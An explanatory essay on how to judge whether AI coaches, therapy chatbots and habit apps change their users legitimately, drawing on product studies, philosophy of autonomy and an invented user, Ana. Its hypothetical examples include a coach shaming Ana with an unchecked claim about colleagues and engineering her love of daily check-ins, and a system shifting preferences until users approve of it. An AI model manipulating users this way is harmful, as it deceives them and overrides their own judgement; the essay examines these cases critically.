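# Judging whether an AI coach, therapy chatbot or habit app changes its users legitimately

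## What these systems change, and what a judgement of legitimacy is about

People use AI coaches, therapy chatbots and habit apps to become more organised, less anxious, fitter or sober. Most software changes its users only incidentally, but companies offer these programs specifically to help people change. Anyone who designs, buys, approves or audits such a program therefore needs to judge whether the company changes people in a way they could accept. Neither users' approval of the program nor its effectiveness is enough to establish this.

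### The systems

A coaching system helps someone who is broadly well to get better at something, usually work. One example is Loop, launched in October by EZRA, the coaching arm of the staffing company Adecco Group (EZRA, 2026). Businesses buy it for their managers, who each get an accredited human coach and an AI partner called Cai. Cai keeps a record of past conversations, the manager's priorities and facts about the organisation. EZRA reports that AI support did better than human coaches on task skills such as prioritising and goal setting, that humans did better on interpersonal skills, and that the two together raised the chance of behavioural change by 37%. These are the seller's own figures, but they show that the product is meant to change how managers behave.

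Therapy chatbots, such as Ash from the New York company Slingshot AI, aim to relieve distress. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new Ash users over four weeks; three of the four authors hold positions at the company. They asked users how satisfied they were with their lives and relationships, how well they slept, and on how many days of the past week they had left home. Only the last question concerns behaviour, while the others concern how users feel about their lives.

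Habit apps reward repetition. Habitica, which has more than five million downloads on Google Play and was updated in November 2026, turns a to-do list into a role-playing game. When the user ticks off a chore, her character earns gold and experience, and the app counts her streaks. Its makers promise to keep people "motivated and organized" and advertise no AI. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, wrote that ordinary health apps record data and encourage a fixed set of behaviours, whereas an AI health app could work out from a user's data which behaviour would benefit her most, then choose the prompts that have worked best on similar people. Products of roughly this sort have since reached the mass market. Google has replaced its Fitbit app with Google Health, which has an AI Health Coach as a main feature. Bhatia (2026), in *I've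 used Google Health for 2 months*, liked much of it but complained that the AI remembers too much and that users have too little control over their data.

General chatbots now do the same work, though they are not sold for it. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite a nationally representative study in which 22.2% of young adults had used AI tools for mental health advice, and another in which 17.2% of college students had used ChatGPT for mental health support. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI showed how a general chatbot responded when a user asked whether it could act like a therapist. The chatbot said yes, added that it had no licence, and offered reflective listening and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Slingshot's own product, Ash, answered the same question by saying it was not a therapist. Slingshot chose the example to flatter Ash, but the general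 chatbot's answer fairly described what such systems will do on request.

Labels are therefore a poor guide to what kind of system an assessor is judging. Slingshot AI introduced Ash to the public in July 2025 with *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, but later told the regulator that Ash was a "consumer wellbeing app" and no replacement for psychotherapy. A better guide is what the system is set up to change and what its developers reward it for during training. Van Swearingen and colleagues define a purpose-built system partly as one whose developers train it on signals of health improvement, in addition to or instead of usage and user satisfaction.

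### The parties, and an invented example

Three parties have a stake in the change. The user is the person whose habits or character the system is meant to change. The operator is the company that runs the system, writes its instructions and chooses what it is optimised for. The payer is anyone other than the user who pays for the system. Habitica's users largely fund it themselves through in-app purchases, although advertisers contribute too.

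When someone other than the user pays for one of these systems, they usually want something for themselves. EZRA tells employers that teams under coached managers resolved customer problems 18% faster, which benefits the firm more directly than the manager. Insurers also pay. In *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, a professor in Georgia describes a nutrition app that her insurance covers. Vitality, which makes behaviour-change platforms for insurers, aims to improve both its customers' well-being and its own bottom line, according to Sadowski's *The Promise and Peril of AI Health and Wellness Coaches* (2024). *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), a second study of Ash, compared active users with people who had registered but not become active. The active users reported better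 mental and physical health. They also reported better results on acute care use and functioning at work, which are the outcomes an insurer or employer would pay for. People chose for themselves whether to become active, and the researchers warn against concluding that Ash caused the difference.

A payer's interest can still be legitimate. A manager may well want to solve customers' problems faster. But the payer's and user's interests are not guaranteed to overlap, so this needs checking in each case.

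Kühler would add the AI system itself to the parties. A reviewer objected that when an insurer compels patients to use a health app, the insurer is the one interfering with them. Kühler replied that when parents tell an older child to watch a younger one, the parents are responsible, but the older child really does interfere. The analogy works for the question of who acts, but it helps less with who is accountable, because a program cannot justify itself to the user or compensate her. An assessor would therefore question people at the operator and the payer.

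Ana, an invented user, works for a mid-sized firm and wants to become more organised. Her employer has bought an AI coach for its staff, here called the example coach. Ana talks to it most days, and it reminds her of things, suggests routines and keeps notes on her progress. The employer pays the operator a fee for each monthly active user, meaning anyone on staff who opens the coach at least once in the month. Ana pays nothing. The operator therefore earns the same from her whether or not she becomes more organised, and earns nothing from her once she has learned what she wanted and stopped using the coach. This arrangement is ordinary and does not prove that the operator has done anything wrong.

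### Four targets of change

"More organised" can mean several things, and they differ in how much Ana hands over.

| Target | What it is | What it could be for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A single act | She answers an overdue message after a reminder |
| Habit | Behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation | She writes tomorrow's task list whenever she shuts her laptop |
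| Trait | A lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way | She is orderly and punctual at work, at home and on holiday |
| Value | Something she cares about and judges by | She thinks of an unplanned day as a wasted one |

The demands on the system increase down the table. Ana sees a reminder, can ignore it, and can decide again tomorrow. A habit removes some of that protection because she no longer decides each time, so she has to agree earlier, when she picks the routine, and she needs a way to drop it. A trait also affects parts of her life where she didn't ask for help. She wanted a tidier working week, but her friends may find that she no longer improvises on trips.

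Changes to values are the hardest to judge, because Ana uses her values to judge everything else, including the coach. If the coach has changed them, her later approval is weak evidence in its favour, since the coaching that changed her values may also have produced the approval. An operator that wants to change a value therefore has to tell her beforehand what it is trying to change, and get her agreement while she still holds the old value.

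The ranking is about what the process must secure, not how high the stakes are. A single act, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, can do more damage than gradually becoming tidier over years.

A system's effects also spread beyond the target its designers picked. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that preferences shape behaviour, but that behaviour often comes first and the liking for it follows. Designers of behaviour change leave out this second effect when they defend their work, as they often do, by saying that they only influence what people do and leave every option open. In the paper's framework, a gain in skill can also shift a preference, because people tend to prefer activities that have become easy for them, and so can the surroundings in which people choose. In Ana's case, the coach makes planning easy, she plans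 every day, she comes to enjoy it, and after a while she ranks it above things that used to matter more to her, though nobody set out to change her values. The framework is a causal diagram based on earlier psychology, and it gives no estimate of how far any AI system changes anyone's preferences. But it is enough to show that targeting only behaviour does not settle what an operator is responsible for.

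### Traits move more than people expect

Ana would probably find it odd to hear that a workplace coach might change her personality, and *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most Americans would too. The study concerns the Big Five, the standard set of traits in personality psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly, reliable and self-disciplined, is closest to Ana's goal.

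The researchers first asked 887 Americans, a sample representative by sex, age and race, how much each of 25 characteristics changes on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated the Big Five personality traits, volunteering and churchgoing as the seven that change least. They considered conscientiousness the most changeable of the five traits, but still less changeable than income, health, self-esteem and life satisfaction.

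The second part used eight long-running panel surveys from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 people in total. For each characteristic the researchers estimated the average level *m* at every age, in standard deviations, and computed two quantities:

- net change = *m*(90) − *m*(15)
- cumulative change = the sum of |*m*(*a*+1) − *m*(*a*)| over all ages *a* from 15 to 89

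The first measure is the difference between start and end, while the second, cumulative change, adds up every rise and fall along the way. Average conscientiousness was 0.48 standard deviations higher at age 90 than at 15, a change about as large as the rise in personal income (0.46) or the fall in life satisfaction (0.51). Its cumulative change was 1.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.38 for life satisfaction and 1.43 for self-esteem. The figure for income was higher, at 2.28, but no characteristic outside the Big Five had a significantly larger cumulative change than conscientiousness.

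Part of each cumulative total may be noise, because taking absolute values turns random variation between one age and the next into apparent change. More importantly, the figures are population averages over 75 years of life in four rich democracies, whereas Ana will use her coach for months. Wright and colleagues say that being malleable over a lifespan is not the same as being changeable on purpose, though they think the first supports the second. They also cite a 2026 study by Krämer and others in which using self-help products was not associated with personality change over two years. So it would be wrong to assume that a habit app greatly changes its users.

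Traits can change, however, and people do not expect them to. Wright and colleagues suggest that people rarely think of self-help as personality change, because its sellers talk about specific behaviours and habits. Yet psychologists expect traits to change through changes in behaviour and habit. A phone-based coach can aim at traits openly, as the one in the PEACH trial did, and then its users at least know what they signed up for. The example coach could also change Ana's traits, though she agreed only to better task lists. She will not ask about a side effect she believes is impossible, so the operator has to raise it.

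Operators can also check for changes they did not intend. Van Swearingen and colleagues worried that a flattering chatbot might inflate its users' opinions of themselves, so they asked people at the start and after four weeks how far they agreed that they had special abilities that others lack. The average barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale. This is only weak reassurance, because it rests on one question over four weeks with no comparison group. It is still the right sort of check, and an assessor could reasonably ask the example coach's operator for an equivalent.

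### What legitimacy means

A change is legitimate when the user could accept the process that produced it, whether or not the result is good. That acceptance has to come with an understanding of how the process works, so clicking through the installation screens is not enough. Kühler compares this to letting a friend influence your everyday decisions. You may have welcomed the help in general and still object when the friend hides a worthwhile option because he thinks it is bad for you.

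Suppose the example coach tells Ana that most of her colleagues have planned their day by nine. Nobody has checked whether this is true. She is stung, starts planning at eight, and within three months is as organised as she had hoped. The coach has worked, but the change is still illegitimate because it depended on a claim that Ana would have rejected had she known nobody had checked it. Now suppose instead that the coach explains each routine it proposes, Ana agrees to try them, and nothing changes. Her employer has wasted its money, but Ana has no complaint about how the coach treated her.

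Lawfulness is also separate from legitimacy. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues discuss prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. That prohibition would not have covered a hidden technique that left its target happier, but the technique would still be illegitimate if she could not have accepted it while fully aware of it.

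Whether Ana ends up better off is only part of judging whether the coach changed her legitimately. Courtney Simpson, a psychologist whom the Associated Press interviewed about game features in nutrition apps, roughly takes the view that outcomes are what matter. She says gamification is not bad in itself, and what counts is what it promotes. Her test is the right one to apply first when calorie targets are dangerously low, but it has two weaknesses as a complete standard. First, somebody has to decide what counts as better off. If the operator decides, Ana's own view is left out, but if she decides after the coach has changed her values, the coach has partly shaped her verdict. Second, results take months to arrive, while an assessor can inspect the process before the first employee logs in.

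A standard of process can also be too cautious, so designers can't treat keeping people exactly as they were as a safe default. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* describes two ways for an AI system to go wrong: it may cause illegitimate changes in what people value, or it may prevent legitimate ones. The example coach would do the second if Ana came to feel that she should work less and it kept steering her back to the productivity goals she entered in January.

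### The questions, in order

For the example coach, or a real one, an assessor has seven things to find out:

1. Does Ana endorse the change, and the way the coach brings it about, once she understands both?
2. If her values shift along the way, does her earlier or her later judgement count?
3. Do the coach's techniques engage her judgement, or do they exploit her weaknesses?
4. Is the coach still optimised for her goal, or has the operator's or the employer's goal taken its place?
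5. Has she in fact changed, and did the coach cause it?
6. What harm or dependence has come with the change?
7. What do the law and professional codes require?

The questions come in this order because later answers depend on earlier ones. An assessor has to know what Ana wanted before measuring whether she has changed in that way, and a measured improvement means little if the coach has been pursuing someone else's goal. An assessor with a deadline may still prefer to start with the law, since a clear breach settles the matter early, though passing the legal check leaves the other six questions open.

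## Testing whether the user endorses the change

When Ana signed up, she said she wanted to become more organised, but that is only part of endorsing the change. Endorsement is her considered approval of a change and of the way the coach brings it about. Philosophers disagree about what makes approval considered, and their disagreement affects what an assessor should ask Ana and what the operator should keep on file.

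### What counts as endorsing a change

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account begins with desires about desires. On Sunday evening Ana wants to plan her week and also wants to watch television. If she wants the desire to plan to be the one she acts on, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Wanting to have a desire without wanting to act on it is weaker. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. Ana may similarly be curious about how it feels to enjoy colour-coded calendars, without wanting a coach to turn her into someone who enjoys them.

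Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug even though he sides against the craving. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, the addict can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". The wanton also has conflicting desires but does not care which wins. Most people who download a habit app are probably closer to the unwilling addict, because they already side with one of their desires. On Frankfurt's account, a coach that helps this desire win makes them freer.

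To "side" with a desire could mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that identifying with a desire might mean only acknowledging it as part of oneself, which an addict can do with his craving. It might instead mean approving of the desire, but that is too strict, because people have many traits that are authentically theirs but that they would rather not have. Partly for this reason, according to *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin dropped identification from his theory and required only that people be able to ask themselves whether they identify with a desire.

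A more serious problem, which already made Ana's later approval weak evidence, is that the coach may have produced her approval. Checking it against a still higher wish doesn't solve this, because the coach may have produced that wish too, and there is no obvious place to stop.

John Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry and revised it in 2025, answers by looking at the person's history. Roughly, a desire is Ana's own if she would not reject it on seeing how she came to have it, provided nothing distorts her reflection. She need not love her task list, as long as she does not feel alienated from it once she knows that history. Christman concedes that it is unclear whether adding history escapes the objections to Frankfurt, since somebody still has to decide what distorts reflection. But Ana needs a record to judge how she came to have a desire, so the operator should keep a readable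 log of what the coach told her and why. If the coach had stung her with an unchecked claim about her colleagues' planning, she could see that in the log and reject it.

Frankfurt and Christman describe someone who can already judge the thing she is moving towards. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who cannot do so yet. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that Callard thinks a person can act rationally on an "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect grasp" of a value, as long as she knows that her grasp is incomplete. Callard calls the reasons for such action proleptic, meaning that they appeal both to who the person is now and to who she is trying to become. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* adds that Callard rejects the picture of self-change as one big decision from which the rest follows automatically. In her view, the work goes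 on throughout, and others help with it. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes her as writing that "Aspirants are characteristically needy people," and she counts coaches among those they need.

If Callard is right, an assessor should not require Ana to understand orderliness fully before she starts. She can ask for help pursuing something whose appeal she cannot yet describe. Some critics doubt that people change this way. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* argues that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. Thomason's doubts matter more for coaching. When someone is trying to like yoga, she and her friends may be unable to tell whether she feels relaxed or is telling herself so. Social pressure also creates aspirations, since people know they are supposed to want kale rather than donuts. And some people change without aspiring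 to anything. Thomason imagines getting up early to exercise because no other hour is free, and later discovering that she has become a morning person. Habit apps could easily cause such changes, and a user who never set out to change in that way has not endorsed the change.

Ammann asks how far a person determines a change themselves while it is happening, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend hears something in the music that he has missed. He spends weeks listening attentively, goes to more concerts and gradually comes to love it, and he could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case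 must lie in how she acquired it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a stream of videos about it. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

Ammann leaves Finley's case open. Finley had no idea that jazz might be worth the effort, and the company's commercial incentives probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to step back. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app on any evening. Self-determination comes in degrees, and Ammann gives no threshold below which a change becomes illegitimate. She offers the test as a starting point. Ana falls between Daniel and Finley. She went looking for help, as Daniel did, but a company with its own financial interests chooses what she sees.

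A person does not always want to be able to stop. Ana might ask the coach to hold her to a month of early starts because she expects to want to quit in the first week. She still seems to be directing the change, provided she sets the time limit herself and it is short.

Ammann's test is probably the easiest of the four to apply, because an assessor only has to check whether controls exist for pausing the coach or changing the goal. But a user whose wishes the coach has already altered may never use those controls, so the assessor also needs Christman's log and Ana's own account of which desires she sides with.

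### Preferences about how one changes

We can't infer from Ana's goal how she would like to reach it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, distinguish several attitudes that designers tend to conflate. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preference. For example, someone enjoys a film and wishes she didn't, or dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself. A conative preference is about what a person would like to prefer in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. A preference-change preference is about what causes one's preferences to change. A person may be glad for practice or reading to change her tastes but object if an advertiser does it.

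Ana may want to become a planner and be happy to get there through practice and good arguments, but object to getting there through embarrassment. An operator that knows only her goal cannot tell which methods she would accept. Ashton and Franklin make the same point about recommender systems. Some users welcome a preference shift that the system caused, and causal analysis cannot reveal which users do. This is a problem for proposals to penalise systems for shifting users' preferences "unnaturally", one of which defined natural shifts as those that a random selection of content would cause.

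Ashton and Franklin propose telling the user how a recommendation is likely to change her and asking whether she minds, much as film classifications warn viewers before a film begins. They also suggest that the system show the user what it has inferred about her, so that she can correct it. They admit that a system could first change the user's meta-preferences and then obtain her consent through the proper procedure. Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though a serious illness can alter them, and Ashton and Franklin say nobody knows how easily a recommender could. It is therefore sensible to record Ana's meta-preferences before the coach can affect them.

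### Approval afterwards and approval beforehand

Many operators will want to rely on satisfied users. The trouble with this shows up clearly in the formal model that Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose for AI systems that influence what people want. At each time *t* the world is in state *x*, the user has preferences *θ* and beliefs *b*, the system takes an action *a*, and the interface presents things in a manner *m*. What comes next depends on all of them:

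(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Write *τ* for the whole history up to the final time *T*. Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement is then, in essence,

*D*(*τ*; *θ*_T) ≤ *ε*

where *D* is the user's dissatisfaction with the history when she judges it by her final preferences *θ*_T, and *ε* is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

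Under the transition rule, however, the system's actions help determine *θ*_T, so the system can also satisfy the condition by changing the user's preferences until she approves of however it treated her. Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this condition alone. They also want bounds on manipulation and safeguards for the accuracy of the user's beliefs. An operator whose only evidence is a satisfaction survey in the sixth month has no evidence that either is in place.

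Approval given beforehand has the opposite problem. The coach has not yet influenced it, but Ana gives it without knowing what an organised life is like. The philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew have written about how people can choose rationally when the choice will change what they value. In January, Ana can judge the coach's methods better than the results. She can tell quite well whether she minds being compared with colleagues, but she is much less able to tell whether she will like being a person who plans everything.

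So it makes sense to ask users both before and after the change. If Ana approves in January and again in June, the two answers together are much better evidence than either alone, because the coach can't have produced the January answer and inexperience can't explain the June one.

A user's answers can also vary more or less at random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral preferences shift over time, designers have to find out why before deciding what to do. Some shifts reflect better-formed preferences, which a system should follow, while others are closer to random variation, which it should tolerate but not follow. If Ana's answer changes once, that is therefore a reason to ask her about it before changing course.

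Asking users whether they endorse a change itself influences their answer. Kanwal and Tran recall the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Similarly, more users will choose to continue if asked "Shall we keep building on your progress?" than if asked "Do you want to carry on or stop?" Someone other than the coach should ask, using neutral wording.

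### Goals that come from pressure or poor options

Ana might approve of the change before, during and after it, even though her circumstances pushed her into wanting it. Suppose she misses deadlines because she is doing the work of two people. She sees no prospect of a lighter load, so she comes to want to be someone who copes with it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to the options available. Even if the coach helps her honestly and effectively, she ends up adapting to a job that her employer should have changed.

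Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care, risk, obedience and speaking up for themselves. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a related distinction between satisfying a preference a system has induced and honouring an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can revise. It asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices.

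Some philosophers hold that a person is not autonomous if others severely constrain how she forms her preferences, even if she freely accepted the constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection, that this rule counts people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist approves of. It also notes the reply that philosophers who judge only the process already set strict conditions on the circumstances in which people reflect.

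For a workplace coach the second approach seems right, mainly because the alternative requires an outsider to tell Ana that she does not really want what she says she wants. An assessor can ask about her options without overruling her, such as whether she would still want this goal if her workload fell by a fifth, and whether anyone at work would notice if she stopped using the coach. If she would drop the goal with a lighter workload, the coach should bring up the workload and let her decide. If her manager would notice, she has little real freedom to stop, and the employer has to fix that before her approval can count for much.

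### Consent to influence that bypasses reasoning

Suppose Ana agrees to a technique that works without engaging her judgement, such as prompts timed for when she is tired and least likely to argue. Does her agreement make the technique legitimate?

The argument against relying on Ana's earlier consent is that consent has force because it expresses a person's judgement. A technique that bypasses reasoning bypasses that judgement while it operates, so Ana is badly placed to notice misuse or to withdraw. Her agreement in January would then cover things in March that she never had a proper chance to assess. Disclosure does not obviously help. Ashton and Franklin, following the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, hold that someone can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works.

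The reply is that people often do this to themselves, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room or taking a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant. They use reason in deciding to do so, and forbidding it would leave unwilling addicts to their cravings. Ashton and Franklin also describe manipulation as done without the target's permission, which suggests that permission matters.

The reply works for narrow techniques, where Ana knows what the technique is and which behaviour it targets, has chosen the date it ends, and can review it at a calm moment. It fails when the technique influences her approval itself. If the coach asks whether she wants to continue just after praising her, her yes is very weak evidence that she endorses the change, and no earlier agreement can strengthen it. Ana's consent can therefore validate influence on whether she plans her week, but not on how she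 judges the coach.

### Helping users say what they want

Most people state their goals vaguely, which makes endorsement hard to test. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, studied what kind of help makes goals clearer. In December 2024 they recruited 576 people in the UK, randomly assigned each to one of five chatbots, and analysed the 543 who passed attention checks. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes setting a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and making an if-then plan that tied an action to a cue.

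The control chatbot explained the principles of good goals and plans in two fixed messages and accepted whatever people typed. The guidance chatbot led them through scripted steps without a language model. The suggestion chatbot used the same steps but added three examples that the language model GPT-4o tailored to the person's goal. The feedback chatbot used GPT-4o to check each answer and ask about whatever was missing. The last chatbot combined all these features. Independent coders scored each goal for its time frame and measurability, and each plan for whether it contained a cue, an action, an explicit link between them, and a time or place.

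| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Intention to act (self-rated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All features | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Scripted guidance beat the control on both quality scores. Tailored suggestions added nothing detectable, whereas feedback produced a further large gain. The design explains much of this difference. The suggestion chatbot gave its examples before people answered and then moved on, however vague the answer was. The feedback chatbot stayed on the same step until the goal had a date and a measurable outcome, which were exactly what the coders scored. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can get people to write goals that meet set criteria. It doesn't show whether the goals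 suited people better or whether people reached them, because it ended with a questionnaire straight after the chat.

The last column matters more for endorsement. People who used the full chatbot reported a weaker intention to act than people who used the control (p = .005). Their commitment to the goal was also slightly lower on average, but not significantly so. Schimpf and colleagues offer several explanations. Spelling out a goal may have made people more aware of its downsides, or they may have felt that the more elaborate chatbots had taken away their control over the goal. They add that a weaker intention could be healthy if it stops people from sticking to goals that don't suit them.

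These explanations call for different responses. If Ana's enthusiasm drops because she has seen what daily planning would require, she may be right to give up the goal. If it drops because the goal no longer feels like hers, the coach should return to her original wording. The operator has to ask her which it is, and should not treat the drop as a motivation problem to fix. Schimpf and colleagues also recommend helping people reflect on their broader aims and likely obstacles before they commit to anything.

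The feedback chatbot had instructions to give no examples, and to add no new information when it summarised the person's goal. These restrictions are worth copying because they let the chatbot press people to be precise without supplying the content.

Making a goal more precise can also narrow it. Ammann, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, warns that once people turn a value into a metric, they tend to stop noticing what the metric leaves out, as students focused on their grade average may lose sight of curiosity. If Ana's goal becomes an empty inbox by five o'clock, she may forget that she wanted to keep her promises to people. The record should therefore keep her original sentence and list the measurable plan beneath it as something she can replace.

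### Asking why the user lapsed

Users also change their minds without saying so, and a lapse may be the first sign. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have worked on "alignment dialogues", in which a support agent asks why its advice did not fit and updates its model of the user. In one of their scenarios, a woman who wants to eat less sugar puts sweets in her online basket because her birthday is coming up, so an agent that only counted lapses would misjudge her.

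Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, tested how such an agent should ask. Each of the 234 participants named a health goal and three situations in which they would struggle to keep to it, then discussed one randomly chosen situation with a scripted chatbot. One group answered a series of open questions, including "Why is it important to you?" Another answered focused questions about the social side of the situation, its context and the personal values involved. A third group answered the same focused questions, but with lists of answers to choose from.

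The open questions left people feeling less pride in themselves than the focused ones did (2.57 against 2.89 on a five-point scale), and people rated the conversation lower. Later answers also added less, with 83% of answers to the opening question containing something new but only 27% of answers to the fourth. People who chose from lists thought the resulting summary of their reasons was less complete (3.78 against 4.17 out of five). The style of question made no clear difference to shame or guilt. These differences are modest, and people were discussing imagined lapses, so real ones may be more painful to discuss. Still, focused questions with room for a free answer seem like a reasonable default.

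*Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) reports an earlier focus group in which people often felt judged or guilty when the agent probed their values, and found explicit talk of values annoying or passive-aggressive. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, which draws out a client's own reasons for change, face a similar difficulty. Asking Ana what got in the way on Friday is likely to work better than asking what her values are.

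Chen acknowledges that the researchers treated tasks such as going to the gym as people's goals without first asking what the tasks were for. But a user may lapse because they disagree with the goal. Chen gives the example of someone who rejects a weight-loss goal because she finds it psychologically harmful, not because she is ignorant or weak-willed. An assessor can check for this by reading a sample of the coach's conversations about lapses and counting how many end with the user changing or dropping the goal. If they all end with a new plan for the old goal, the coach is persuading people while appearing to consult them.

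Chen also considers users who wholeheartedly want something harmful, such as exercising to a dangerous degree or skipping medication against medical advice. The agent could refuse, redirect them gently or bring in a human expert, since an operator is not obliged to help with everything a user endorses.

### The endorsement record

The operator should question each user before, during and after coaching, and keep a short record of the answers. Before coaching starts, the user fills in a form separate from the coach, stating her goal in her own words, where it came from, which methods she accepts and refuses, what must not change, and when to stop. During coaching, someone asks her again at fixed intervals and after repeated lapses, and reminds her that she can slow down, stop or choose a different goal. Afterwards, she takes a break from the coach so that its influence has some time to fade.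 She then answers the questions again, reads her original answers and the log of the coach's methods, and says whether she objects to anything. The operator should put the same questions to people who quit, since those who stay are the most likely to approve.

Ana will not answer candidly if her employer can read what she writes. The healthcare experts whom Chen interviewed insisted that patients should know what a conversational agent collects about them and how others will use it, and the same should hold for employees. An auditor who has permission to read Ana's answers should see her own sentences as well as a summary. When Chen asked people to act as a lifestyle coach, those who read the original dialogue understood the user's situation best, though they took longer than those who read a structured list.

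Here is Ana's record. Both she and the record are invented. She stopped using the coach at the end of April and answered the last set of questions two weeks later.

| | January, before | March, during | May, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I want to stop forgetting what I've promised people." | The same | "I hardly forget anything now, and I'm glad." |
| Where it came from | Her last review mentioned missed deadlines, but she would want this anyway | Her workload has grown, and she has asked her manager to move one project | She would keep the goal in any job |
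| Methods | Accepts reminders, and routines that come with reasons. Refuses comparisons with colleagues and messages after seven | Drops the Friday review after skipping it four times, because she collects her niece on Fridays | Has read the log and objects to one reminder that called her "behind" |
| What must not change | Unplanned weekends, and her view that an idle day is not a wasted one | Has noticed no change | Plans most Saturdays, feels uneasy when she doesn't, and says she prefers it this way |
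| When to stop | At the end of April, or as soon as she dreads opening the coach | Confirms this | Stopped on time, and wants only the reminders back |

Ana's endorsement of the change at work is about as strong as an operator could hope for. She wanted the change before the coach had any influence on her, she dropped a routine that did not fit, and she still approves after reading how the coach went about it. The operator should remove the reminder she objected to.

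A satisfaction survey in May would have counted the change to her Saturdays as a success, because she likes it. But in January she had listed Saturdays among the things the coach must not touch. She wants the reminders back, but the operator should send them only on working days until someone has shown her both entries and discussed them with her.

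## Choosing between the user's earlier and later values

An assessor who judges the coach by Ana's January values will count her planned Saturdays as a harm, while one who uses her May values will count them as a benefit. Both can claim to respect what Ana wants. They disagree about which of her judgements should count, and more data about her won't settle that.

Suppose the employer can give Ana one of four things for a year. She scores each possible year out of ten, once by her current values and once by the values she would hold at the end of that year.

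| What Ana gets | Score by earlier values | Score by later values |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 5 |
| Plain coaching | 7 | 7 |
| An engineered love of daily check-ins | 3 | 10 |
| A hard change she asked for | 4 | 9 |

Plain coaching gives Ana reminders and routines, along with the reasons for them, and doesn't change her values. In the check-in option, the coach uses well-timed praise to make her love talking to it every day, which she now regards as a chore. In the last option, Ana has asked the coach to help her become comfortable with turning colleagues down. She likes being the person who always helps, so by her present values a year of refusing people is worse than no help from the coach. She asked anyway because she wants to care less about being liked.

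Plain coaching is best by Ana's earlier values, and the check-in option is best by her later ones. A cautious assessor might accept an option only if it is better than no help by both sets of values. Only plain coaching meets that standard, so the rule excludes the engineered love of check-ins but also the change Ana asked for.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could only learn by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she values. Becoming a parent is the usual example and tends to do both. Someone facing such a choice can't estimate how good the new life would be for her, and the values she would use for the estimate may change if she chooses it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests that the choice then depends partly on whether the person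 wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. In January, Ana could say whether she wanted to discover this, even though she couldn't yet judge how good the result would be.

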